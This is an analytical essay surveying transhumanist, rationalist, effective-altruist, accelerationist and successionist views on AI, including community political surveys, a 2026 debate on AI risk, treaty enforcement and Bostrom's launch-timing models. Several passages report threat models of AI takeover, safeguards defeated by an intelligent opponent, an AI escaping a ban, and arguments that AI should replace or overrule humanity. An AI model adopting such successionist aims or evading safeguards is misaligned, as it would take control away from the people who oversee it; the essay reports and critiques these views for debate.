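### The worthy successor

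Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has turned Moravec's idea into a programme. He wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. About 100 guests attended an earlier symposium of his in a $30 million mansion above the Golden Gate, according to a *WIRED* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

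In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gives a first-hand account by a reporter who had promised to name only the main speakers. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have better experiences than people can imagine. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, answered that AI could remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

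Faggella's argument requires the successor to be conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. If people handed the world to machines that felt nothing, they would end the consciousness he wants to spread and could not reverse the decision.

People who talk about successors disagree about what has to survive. After the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that human extinction would be acceptable to him because he thought the human spirit would live on in AIs trained on human writing. A biologist in the same conversation wanted people to merge with AI, but expected only a select few to make it through.

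Others want human values to continue and improve, and Faggella interviews them too on his podcast, The Trajectory. His guests include the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the former Extropian Anders Sandberg, each in an episode named after him. Aaronson's episode is about an AI that develops human values without replacing them, and Carlsmith's "successor" is a wiser civilisation that uses AI. Appearing on the podcast is therefore not evidence that someone wants humanity to die out.

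An essay in Forethought's newsletter proposes handing many important decisions to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophical thought. It warns that permanently locking in today's human values would probably forfeit almost all of the future's potential value. Someone could accept this argument and still want people to live long and well, but once AIs made those decisions, whether people did so would depend on the AIs' values.

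In *Alignment and Succession*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor rejects any theory that tells people to maximise a quantity such as entropy, because the best possible world might then be a uniform cloud of gas. The contributor also thinks people may one day favour succession simply because they admire their own AI as compassionate, intelligent and poetic. But people can greatly admire someone without wanting to die and be replaced by them.

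### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that delaying most technology does great harm, but thought AI needed special care because it could replace humans as the cleverest beings on the planet. He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development and favours protections that give no government or company new power over people.

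One technology he favours is far-ultraviolet light, which damages viruses in the air while the outer layer of human skin absorbs most of it. If each person with a new virus would normally infect two others, and lamps in schools, offices and trains prevent 60% of infections, each person infects only 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out. The lamps would work the same way against natural and engineered viruses, and nobody would have to monitor the population or identify the attacker first. Engineers still have to make the lamps cheap and deal with the small amounts of ozone they produce.

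Few uses of AI are as purely defensive as this. A program that finds flaws in software helps both owners who want to repair them and thieves who want to exploit them. Buterin accepted that d/acc might not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Verdon and Andreessen would be unlikely to call that accelerationism. In the longer run, Buterin hoped that people would keep up with AI by connecting their brains to it. This is an old transhumanist hope and quite different from Faggella's.

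### How much influence do they have?

Vox reports that successionism is becoming highly influential. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his online profile and invested in Verdon's company. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for siding with humans against digital minds. But nobody counted how many guests agreed with Faggella, and Tan may have invested in Verdon's company because he liked its hardware. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent long periods among Silicon Valley's AI researchers, found that they have various motives for building advanced AI. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with her, only "a few" of them hope for a world run by machines.

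*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views might spread among AI researchers because people who build something they know to be dangerous want a story in which they are heroes and the future is good, which successionism provides. The same kind of explanation would apply equally well to some rationalists' belief that they are saving the world.

Andreessen's political influence is easier to document. In August 2025 his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fundraising network that opposes strict regulation of AI and started with more than $100 million. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, became a White House adviser on AI that year. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas links FM-2030 and More to today's technology billionaires and the American government. He shows that their ideas are alike, but a firm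 that owns shares in AI companies profits from light regulation whether or not its partners hold those ideas.

These groups produced more discussion than new doctrine in 2026. Andreessen's firm began the year by reposting Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation about the manifesto. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that Faggella wants "the right amount" of AI regulation.

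Heads of AI companies publicly reject succession. On 1 May 2026, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". Émile Torres's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, 2026) contrasts this with a 2017 post in which Altman said that people could either merge with machines or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away. Altman presented merging as the way to avoid being replaced, so the two statements are compatible if a merged person still counts as a person.

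In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that rival executives were objecting to a view they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in the critic's newsletter Obsolete, quotes Amodei's reply that he believes no such thing and wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Competitors have an obvious interest in making the accusation, and people who would let an AI make some decisions need not want it to replace humanity.

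## What surveys show about membership and politics

Transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists have often surveyed their own communities. The World Transhumanist Association ran its first survey in 2003, and LessWrong ran its first in 2009. Respondents to all these surveys were self-selected, so the results may not represent the communities as a whole.

Pollsters who pick people at random can estimate their likely error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but organisers who post a survey link and wait for replies cannot. Suppose an association has 1,000 left-wing members and 1,000 libertarians. If 30% of the left-wingers answer but only 15% of the libertarians, the organisers will count 300 against 150 and report that the left leads by two to one. In an association ten times as large, the same response rates would give 3,000 against 1,500, and the organisers would be more confident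 in the same wrong result.

Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* explains why researchers can't easily correct for this in the surveys of effective altruists. Many people don't respond, and response rates probably differ between groups. Nobody has a full list of effective altruists to compare the sample with, and people keep joining and leaving.

Volunteers' answers can still disprove sweeping claims. If 300 transhumanists call themselves left-wing, however they came to take the survey, then transhumanism does not appeal only to libertarians. And when organisers recruit in different ways but keep getting the same lopsided result, recruitment is unlikely to fully explain it.

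### How left-wing was the World Transhumanist Association?

In January 2006, people on the Extropians' list were arguing about whether the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) was socialist. In *Politics of the WTA*, Hughes (2006) replied that it was not, and pointed out that Max More and Natasha Vita-More were its honorary vice-chairs. He then gave the results of two surveys in which members had picked from 21 political labels. The table combines these labels into larger groups.

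| Group | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarians, including anarcho-capitalists and "European Liberals" | 23% | 22% |
| Socialists, including left anarchists and communists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressives, including Greens and social democrats | 21% | 21% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Conservatives, including Christian Democrats and the far right | 4% | 2% |
| Advocates of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
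| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Socialists and progressives together made up 35% of the respondents in 2003 and 38% in 2005. Hughes stressed at the time that the left was below 40%, in reply to people who thought it ran the association. Six years later, after the left had lost its influence over the board, Hughes said it had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives two to one in 2003, 2005 and 2007.

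His own percentages don't quite support this. In 2003 the left had 35% against 27% for libertarians and conservatives, a ratio of 1.3 to one. In 2005 it had 38% against 24%, or 1.6 to one. The European Liberals may explain the difference, since Hughes counted them as libertarians in 2006 but not when he reported a later survey in 2013. Excluding them raises the ratios to 1.7 and 2.2, which supports his claim for 2005 but not for 2003. For 2007 he gave the ratio but not the percentages.

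In the same article, Hughes referred to the "left-leaning majority" of transhumanists. In the 2003 and 2005 surveys, the left was the largest group but not a majority, and about three in ten respondents gave an answer outside the usual political spectrum.

*The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered the two surveys, and dates the first to 2004. About 45% of respondents lived in the United States, roughly the same share as in the whole membership. This suggests that the surveys did not over-represent American members, but it is little evidence that respondents shared the politics of the wider membership. The association had about 3,000 members in 2005, so most answered neither survey.

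Even allowing for non-response, the surveys are good evidence that the association was not mainly libertarian, but they are weaker evidence that the left was ahead. For libertarians to have been a majority of the members in 2005, everyone else would have had to be about three and a half times as likely as libertarians to answer, which is hard to believe. But libertarians would have equalled the left if left-wingers had been only 1.7 times as likely as libertarians to answer, which is quite plausible.

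Survey results also depend on the questions asked. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011), which had 120 members at the end of 2010, asked them about cultural and economic politics separately. On culture, 51% were progressive and 7% conservative, compared with 21% and 35% on economics. This difference supports Hughes's view that people's position on one axis is a poor guide to their position on the other, and a single left-right question would have hidden it.

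### What the members believed

Hughes and his colleagues also wanted a short test people could use to find out whether they were transhumanists. They chose the ten statements that drew the most agreement in 2005. For example, 95% of respondents thought people have a right to use technology to extend their abilities, 92% wanted people to become many times more intelligent, 80% wanted lives lasting hundreds of years, and 78% would consider uploading if it were the only way to remain a conscious person. Hughes proposed that anyone who agrees with at least half of the statements is probably a transhumanist. The test correctly identified 96% of the respondents.

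The test was almost certain to accept the respondents, because it was made of statements they had already agreed with. A good test must also reject people who aren't transhumanists, and this one probably doesn't. Five of the ten statements are that embracing new technology works better than banning it, that progress comes from human effort, that life's meaning does not come from divine revelation, that women should have a right to abortion, and that the well-being of all sentient beings matters. Many secular people who have no wish to live for centuries would agree with all five and pass.

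Respondents differed more on religion. Hughes counted 62% as secular and 24% as religious or spiritual, including Protestants, Buddhists, Hindus and Muslims. In 2007, when the association had about 5,000 members, the religious or spiritual share was a third. Some members argued that a theist could not be a transhumanist at all. Others replied that some people plainly do believe in God and accept the rest of the programme.

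The association published its 2007 survey results in January 2008. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008), a critic, noted that 90% of respondents were male and that almost a third expected new technologies to cause an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could live in one society. Reynolds concluded that many transhumanists were promoting technologies they expected to end badly.

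There are more charitable ways to read these figures. Respondents may have taken "cataclysmic" to mean enormous rather than terrible. Some may not have agreed with the second statement because they did not know whether humans and posthumans could coexist, or because they thought everybody would become posthuman. In *Transhumanists as Nihilists, Continued*, Reynolds (2009) added an unscientific web poll in which readers of Hughes's institute chose *Gattaca*, a film about genetic castes, as the most believable picture of the future. He was perplexed that they still supported enhancement. But someone who expects genetic castes has a good reason to demand equal access to the technology, as Hughes did.

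In the 2007 survey, 16% of respondents called themselves technoprogressive. That was a reasonable share for a new label, but most left-wing members presumably still preferred an older one.

### Technoprogressives and singularitarians in 2013

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) surveyed its readers in 2013 and received more than 400 responses. IEET reported that 48% of respondents called themselves technoprogressive. Respondents could choose as many political labels as they liked. Of the technoprogressives, 69% chose at least one liberal or social-democratic label, 64% one from the New Left, such as "feminist" or "Green", and 34% one from the radical left. Fourteen percent chose a label from the libertarian right, although Hughes had developed technoprogressivism as a criticism of libertarian transhumanism. Because these groups overlap, unlike the earlier surveys' results,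 they can't be used to calculate a ratio of left to right.

Technoprogressives were more enthusiastic about radical technology than the institute's other readers. Among technoprogressives, 68% would consider being frozen if it were their only way to continue living, compared with 41% of the others. Under the same condition, 73% would have their minds copied to computers, compared with 43%. Technoprogressives were also more likely to want human rights for harmless robots that think and feel like people (81%, compared with 54%).

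Hughes reported that almost half of the readers surveyed supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. These rounded shares account for the whole sample, so nearly everyone who supported singularitarianism also supported transhumanism.

About 40% of the technoprogressives were indifferent to or opposed to singularitarianism, as were all the left-wingers who did not support transhumanism. But 58% of the radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everybody else. Hughes suspected that the radicals liked the idea of a sudden break leading to a new social order.

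It is harder to tell what these supporters meant by singularitarianism. Their support was most closely tied to the statement about abrupt and cataclysmic change, which now included the date 2050, but only 52% of supporters agreed with it, as did 31% of the others. If 46 of every 100 respondents were supporters, about 24 supporters and 17 others expected such a change, so around two fifths of the people who expected it did not support singularitarianism. Yudkowsky's activist definition of a singularitarian would have excluded most people in both groups.

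Hughes repeated the survey four years later and, in *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes 2017), put the technoprogressive share at 54%, up from 46% in 2013 (the institute had first reported 48%). He did not give the number of respondents. Two random samples of 400 people would differ by up to about seven points 19 times out of 20 by chance alone, so the increase may be due to chance. Other labels showed larger changes among technoprogressives, with the share who also called themselves democratic socialists rising from 15% to 25% and the share who chose "progressive" falling from 54% to 33%.

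He offered another self-test, this time with 14 statements, and 90% of the technoprogressives agreed with at least ten. It has the same weakness as the old one. Only five of the statements concern human enhancement, so a reader could reject four of those and still reach ten by agreeing with all the others, on topics such as health insurance, abortion rights and genetically modified crops.

### The Terasem survey

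Hank Pellissier, the managing director of Hughes's institute, ran a broader survey in July 2012. Terasem Movement Inc., an organisation that hopes to preserve people's minds as digital files, paid for it. *Transhumanists* (Pellissier, 2012) reports that 818 people answered 49 questions in nine days. Pellissier recruited them mainly through well-connected transhumanists, two of whom told thousands of friends and followers online. The editor of a futurist website refused to post the link because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methodology.

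Nearly half of the respondents were in their twenties, 90% were male, 85% were white and 81% were not religious. Their politics varied more, with a third calling themselves liberal, 27% libertarian, 17% socialist, 16% moderate and 4% Marxist. For the year 2112, 42% predicted a single world government, while 36% predicted either no government or thousands of small states.

The high share of men is one of the firmest results in these surveys. It was about 90% among the association's members in 2007, Pellissier's respondents in 2012 and the institute's technoprogressives in 2013. These groups overlapped, and men may be more willing to answer such surveys, but the difference in willingness would have to be enormous to hide anything close to an equal number of women.

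Pellissier accepted anyone who clicked on the link, so one reader was wrong to welcome the results as an "expert consensus" on what is morally right.

### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

The number of responses to LessWrong's surveys varies widely. *2023 Survey Results* (2024), by a member who writes as Screwtape, lists 166 responses in 2009, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. The 2023 survey received 558 in 32 days. Screwtape had it advertised in one place after another to see how many responses each would bring, which changes who ends up in the sample.

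In 2022, 34% of the respondents were libertarians, 27% liberals and 16% social democrats. A year later, liberals were the largest group at 32%, while libertarians had fallen to 25% and social democrats had risen to 22%. A nine-point fall would be larger than chance usually produces in random samples of this size. But about two thirds of those who answered the question in 2023 said they had never taken an earlier LessWrong survey. The community may have moved left, or the new advertisements may have reached different readers.

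The surveys are also long, so only patient readers are likely to finish them. The plan in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* allows for 95 questions. The section on probability estimates has 15, more than any other section, which fits a community that likes to treat beliefs as forecasts.

Astral Codex Ten, the newsletter that Scott Alexander started after Slate Star Codex, reaches a much larger audience. Its survey drew 5,981 people in 2024, according to *ACX Survey Results 2024*, and 5,975 in 2025. Only 7.4% of the 2025 respondents viewed Donald Trump favourably, up from 4.3% a year earlier, though he had just won an election with about half of the American vote. The readership was clearly unlike the American electorate, but many readers live outside the United States.

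Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* also shows that a community's most vocal members can be unrepresentative. Alexander had the impression that nearly everyone who commented on his articles about crime wanted harsher punishment. Yet 86% of the survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught for the tenth time. Critics and admirers who judge the rationalists by quotations from comment sections can be misled in the same way.

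Many LessWrong users also read Astral Codex Ten, but most of that blog's readers may have little to do with LessWrong. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 89 of the 186 respondents to the LessWrong survey (47.8%) had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. Those 89 people would make up only about 1.5% of a survey with 6,000 respondents.

### Who signs up for cryonics?

In the 2012 LessWrong survey, about a sixth of the site's veterans had signed up for cryonics and none of the newcomers had, yet the veterans gave cryonics a lower chance of working. Alexander found this odd, and the writer Gwern Branwen examines it in *LessWrong and cryonics*.

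One explanation is that a person's estimate hardly affects the decision. Suppose cryonics costs $100,000 and somebody would pay $5 million for a second life. The attempt is worth $1 million to him at a 20% chance of success and $250,000 at 5%. Both are more than it costs, so signing up makes sense at either estimate, and whether he does may depend on how long he has delayed the paperwork. Veterans have had more time to complete it and to hear the objections. Andy McKenzie's analysis of the 2023 answers, listed in LessWrong's *Surveys* index, also found only a weak association between people's estimates and their interest.

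Interest in cryonics differed modestly by political affiliation, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*. Libertarians were slightly more interested than liberals and social democrats, while conservatives and communists were the least interested. Respondents who identified as effective altruists were more interested than the rest, but they were LessWrong readers, and effective altruists who came to the movement through charity may feel differently.

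### Effective altruists

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, in which about 1,850 people answered the questions on priorities. In the same survey, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7% called themselves libertarian.

The "left" group had shrunk since 2022. Unlike LessWrong's organisers, the researchers could compare the answers of people who had taken both surveys. Of 292 who had been centre left in 2022, 84% still were, and 11% had moved to the centre. Quite a few who had been on the left now chose the centre left, enough to account for most of the change, and people on the left did not seem especially likely to drop out of the sample. This suggests that the group shrank mainly because people changed their answers. The comparison can't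 show whether those who did not return had left the movement or just skipped the survey.

The next table covers only surveys in which each person gave one political answer. For LessWrong, "left" means liberals and social democrats. For Terasem, it also includes socialists and Marxists.

| Survey | Left | Libertarian | Left-wingers per libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association, 2003 | 35% | 23% | 1.5 |
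| World Transhumanist Association, 2005 | 38% | 22% | 1.7 |
| Terasem, 2012 | 54% | 27% | 2.0 |
| LessWrong, 2022 | 43% | 34% | 1.3 |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 54% | 25% | 2.2 |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 70% | 7% | 9.6 |

The differences among the first five rows are small enough that they could come from survey wording and recruitment, but the difference in the last row is too large for that. Rationalists and effective altruists share donors, friends and an interest in AI, but libertarians are common among rationalists and rare among effective altruists.

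Their eating habits also differ. In 2024 about 46% of the effective altruists were vegetarian or vegan, compared with 12% of Pellissier's transhumanists. Yet 81% of the association's members had said in 2005 that their ethics covered the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals. For many transhumanists, this principle was probably more about future robots and uploads than about diet.

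### Expectations of disaster

Comparisons over time are hardest for AI risk, because organisers have asked about it so differently. In 2012 Pellissier asked what would happen in the next 50 to 100 years; 56.5% chose accelerating progress followed by a Singularity, and 3.7% chose human extinction. In February 2026, organisers of an event asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. The median among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers was 25%.

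The two surveys measured different things, so the sevenfold gap between their extinction figures does not show that fear grew by that much. Pellissier's respondents had to pick one outcome, and a person who thinks extinction has a 25% chance will still pick the Singularity if that seems more likely. All 818 of them could have held the 2026 median view without any of them choosing extinction. The 2026 attendees were also a small group who had come to a particular event, and half of them thought there was at least an even chance that by 2033 an AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

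## What each community thinks should be done about AI

People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about what to do. Someone who gives it a 25% chance of destroying humanity might want a treaty to stop it, several more years of safety research, or even faster development if they think ageing, war and engineered viruses are worse. Their choice also depends on how suddenly they expect superhuman AI to arrive, what they think will happen if nobody intervenes, and whom they trust with the decision.

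The table gives the views of each community's best-known members.

| Community | Is superhuman AI near? | Does it come abruptly? | What happens by default? | Who should decide? | What should be done now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians (More, Vita-More) | It will come, but perhaps not from today's kind of model | No, a surge | Mostly good, but ageing kills people until it comes | Individuals and firms, unless someone can show probable harm | Keep building and correct mistakes |
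| Technoprogressives (Hughes) | Plausibly | Probably not | The machines' owners keep most of the gains | Elected governments, acting together | Regulate AI and share its benefits |
| Kurzweil and his followers | Human-level AI by 2029, the Singularity by 2045 | No, growth is exponential but smooth | People merge with machines | Inventors and their customers | Keep building and practise tolerance |
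| MIRI's rationalists | Nobody knows, but possibly soon | Probably | Everyone dies | Governments, by treaty | Ban superintelligence |
| Other rationalists and effective altruists (Christiano, Shlegeris) | Possibly soon | Less likely | A serious risk of an AI takeover | AI companies and governments | Fund safety research and watch for failures |
| Accelerationists (Verdon, Andreessen) | The sooner the better | Progress keeps speeding up | Markets produce abundance | Markets | Remove restrictions |
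| Successionists (Faggella) | Near enough to prepare for | No common view | Machines take over, worthy or not | No common view | Aim for a wise and conscious successor |

Nick Bostrom, who now favours speed up to a point, fits none of the rows.

People's views on what to do about AI depend more on how suddenly they expect change than on when they expect it. Hughes, Christiano and More all expect change to be gradual enough for someone to notice failures and correct them. Hughes trusts voters to do this, Christiano trusts researchers, and More trusts people who experiment and compete. If the change takes only days, none of these groups will have time, and only earlier precautions can help. Expected dates explain little of the disagreement, since Kurzweil names a year that is almost here and is among the most cheerful, while MIRI names no year and wants a ban.

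More was already sceptical about a sudden Singularity in 1998, and he returned to the subject in 2025 with two essays, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". A reader's comment on his newsletter quotes him asking whether people could keep technological change accelerating while avoiding an intelligence explosion, so he evidently treats the explosion as an open question.

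Even if the Singularity approaches gradually, there may be a last moment when people can influence it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* illustrates this with an image from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell of a rock balanced on a mountainside. A slight push decides which valley the rock falls into, and nobody can push it back afterwards. The essay concludes that people must act before that moment passes.

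The communities also disagree about the default outcome because the case for doom depends on several claims. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares left open in their 2025 book: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. An optimist needs a reassuring answer to only one of them. Goertzel thinks researchers will learn to give AI good values by working with simple machines. Buterin wants to strengthen defences, and Christiano expects weaker AIs to give warnings and help with the research. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* adds that the book depends on the claim that all existing plans to prevent extinction are clearly doomed. Someone who thinks one of the plans has a decent chance could accept the rest of the book and still oppose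 a ban.

### The debate of 9 January 2026

In January 2026, four veterans of the Extropians' list, Vita-More, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about AI at an online event held by Humanity+, the former World Transhumanist Association. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) invited people to the event and complained that the public debate had narrowed to total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration. Her Human+ AI Project gives the date and describes the discussion as unmoderated, with an opening by Ray Kurzweil. Two written accounts broadly agree on what the four argued. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned summary of the recording, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a writer who admits he belongs to the transhumanist camp.

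Yudkowsky mainly argued that AI developers are building "black boxes", systems whose inner workings they do not understand. He said that any black-box method would end badly, whether or not it used today's language models. Research into reading an AI's thoughts did not reassure him. He compared it to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is cleverer than you and keeps getting cleverer. He had once hoped that a clean design that its makers fully understood would be safe, but watching how people handled AI had made him doubt that they would manage even that.

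More found the argument compelling as a story but not as a proof. He asked why many AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all turn against people, and why they wouldn't settle for good enough instead of pursuing their goals without limit. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as an AI with one goal would. He said that Bill Gates wants many different things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks complicated goals make a machine kind, but several AIs with conflicting goals might still hold one another back, or they might make a bargain that leaves people out.

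More also argued that language models were running out of good training data and had not done anything truly new, so they might not lead to superintelligence. Models have continued to improve since January, which weakens this point. It also doesn't count against Yudkowsky's wider claim, which covers other kinds of black box.

Vita-More proposed "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to the machines' preferences instead of only controlling them. She said all relationships need some slack, and people stop trading with anyone who takes all the gains. This works between parties who need each other, but a superintelligence that could do everything for itself would have less reason to trade. Her stronger objection, on the Human+ AI Project's page, is that the black box and the paperclip machine are metaphors that omit the feedback and oversight shaping real systems, and so make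 a possibility look certain.

Sandberg took a position between the two sides. He said that nobody can prove a messy system safe, but several imperfect safeguards together might be enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. If three safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous failures and fail independently, only one failure in 1,000 gets through all three. But over 1,000 failures, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The model works well for accidents that people can survive and learn from, but badly when a single accident would kill everyone.

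It is also doubtful that the three safeguards would fail independently if an intelligent opponent were looking for weaknesses, since one trick might defeat them all. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail and thought the practical question was whether people could add enough of them. Yudkowsky replied that he was claiming more than a possibility of death, since his book is not titled "like it might maybe possibly kill you".

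Sandberg and Yudkowsky were closer on what to build instead. Sandberg has long favoured uploading human minds, including their values. Yudkowsky had some hope for this, suggesting that a hundred very cautious uploads could alter one of the group, watch what happened, and slowly work towards greater intelligence. He argued that many people start out friendly and that, unlike with an AI, you can check whether making them cleverer has changed this. Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky remained sceptical about improving people or merging them with AI. The accounts are compatible if his doubts were about the merger, or about finishing such work in time. Nobody is close to uploading a person, so his alternative would need a long halt in AI development first.

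### Could a treaty hold?

When Vita-More asked what to do about people who ignore an agreement, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which the United States and China have banned superintelligence and North Korea builds it anyway. The two powers then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they fear AI more than nuclear weapons. He would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war.

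More replied that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development, and that such a regime would threaten humanity's future. The computer scientist Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, has a related worry. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, he regards a single AI that dominates everyone else as the greatest danger, and thinks a pause would make it more likely. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a conversation on the Foresight Institute's podcast, he started from premises similar to Yudkowsky's and reached the opposite conclusion.

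Supporters of a treaty also fear concentrated power. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, MIRI's Malo Bourgon said he worries, apart from the risk of extinction, that anyone who built a superintelligence and kept control of it would be enormously powerful. More and Miller argue that a ban would give too much power to its enforcers or to the first AI to escape it, while Bourgon worries that an unrestricted race would give too much to the company that wins.

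Sandberg thought treaties were stronger than they look, because dull bureaucratic documents shape what states do. He was more worried that AI was becoming smaller and more efficient, whereas nuclear weapons still require large enrichment plants. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox are more hopeful. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they describe a "Plan A" that starts with a verified deal between the United States and China, in which each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other. They report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

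Sandberg's worry applies to the remaining 1%. If AI programs became twice as efficient every year, those hidden chips could do the work of all today's chips in less than seven years. This is why MIRI also wants to ban research into more efficient training. That ban would make the treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on.

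### What a year's delay costs

Yudkowsky told the others that they differed in their predictions, not their values. That may be true of those four, but the argument about delaying AI also depends on values. Max More pointed out that everybody alive is dying of ageing. If AI could cure it, blocking AI would also lead to deaths.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. With about 8.2 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance only if it cut extinction risk by more than 62 ÷ 82, or about 0.76 percentage points.

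The next table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions. The second row measures the loss in years of life, using Bostrom's estimate that people have 40 years left on average.

| Whose lives count | What superintelligence does for them | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | Ends all deaths at once | About 1 in 130 |
| People alive now | Gives ten more years to each person it saves | About 1 in 530 |
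| Everyone who might ever live | Lets them settle the galaxies | About 1 in a billion |

The last row comes from Bostrom (2003), who concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that utilitarians who count possible people should always choose safety over speed. He calculated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, even a long delay loses only a small share of the future. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as a 1% risk of losing everything.

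The answer changes by a factor of about four depending on whether AI stops ageing or only treats diseases, and by a factor of several million depending on whether possible future people count. Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky could therefore agree on every prediction and still disagree about a pause if only one of them cared mainly about people alive now.

Predictions matter most to someone who counts only people alive today. If the risk is 25%, a year's delay is justified if research during that year removes about 3% of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the research would have to remove three quarters of it. These thresholds are somewhat too high, because accidents and other causes would still kill some people after a cure for ageing. The figures also assume that the delay ends, since a pause that became permanent would do far more harm.

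### When to launch

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also noted that someone who counts only existing people must weigh speed against safety. In his 2026 paper, he works out how to balance the two and compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing, people would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, *x* would have to be below one third.

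A choice between now and never makes recklessness look better than it is, so Bostrom next allows people to wait while safety research removes the same share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it. Rearranged, his formula says to launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, *r* is about 0.105. The formula gives these waiting times:

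| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Highest risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, if the starting risk is 50% and research achieves almost nothing, it is best to launch at once, because waiting is useless. If research is very successful, it is also best to launch fairly early, because the research finishes quickly. The best wait is longest when research makes steady but moderate progress. Even then, the launch has almost a one in five chance of killing everybody, which many people would find unacceptable.

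Bostrom expects research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, when they can study the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

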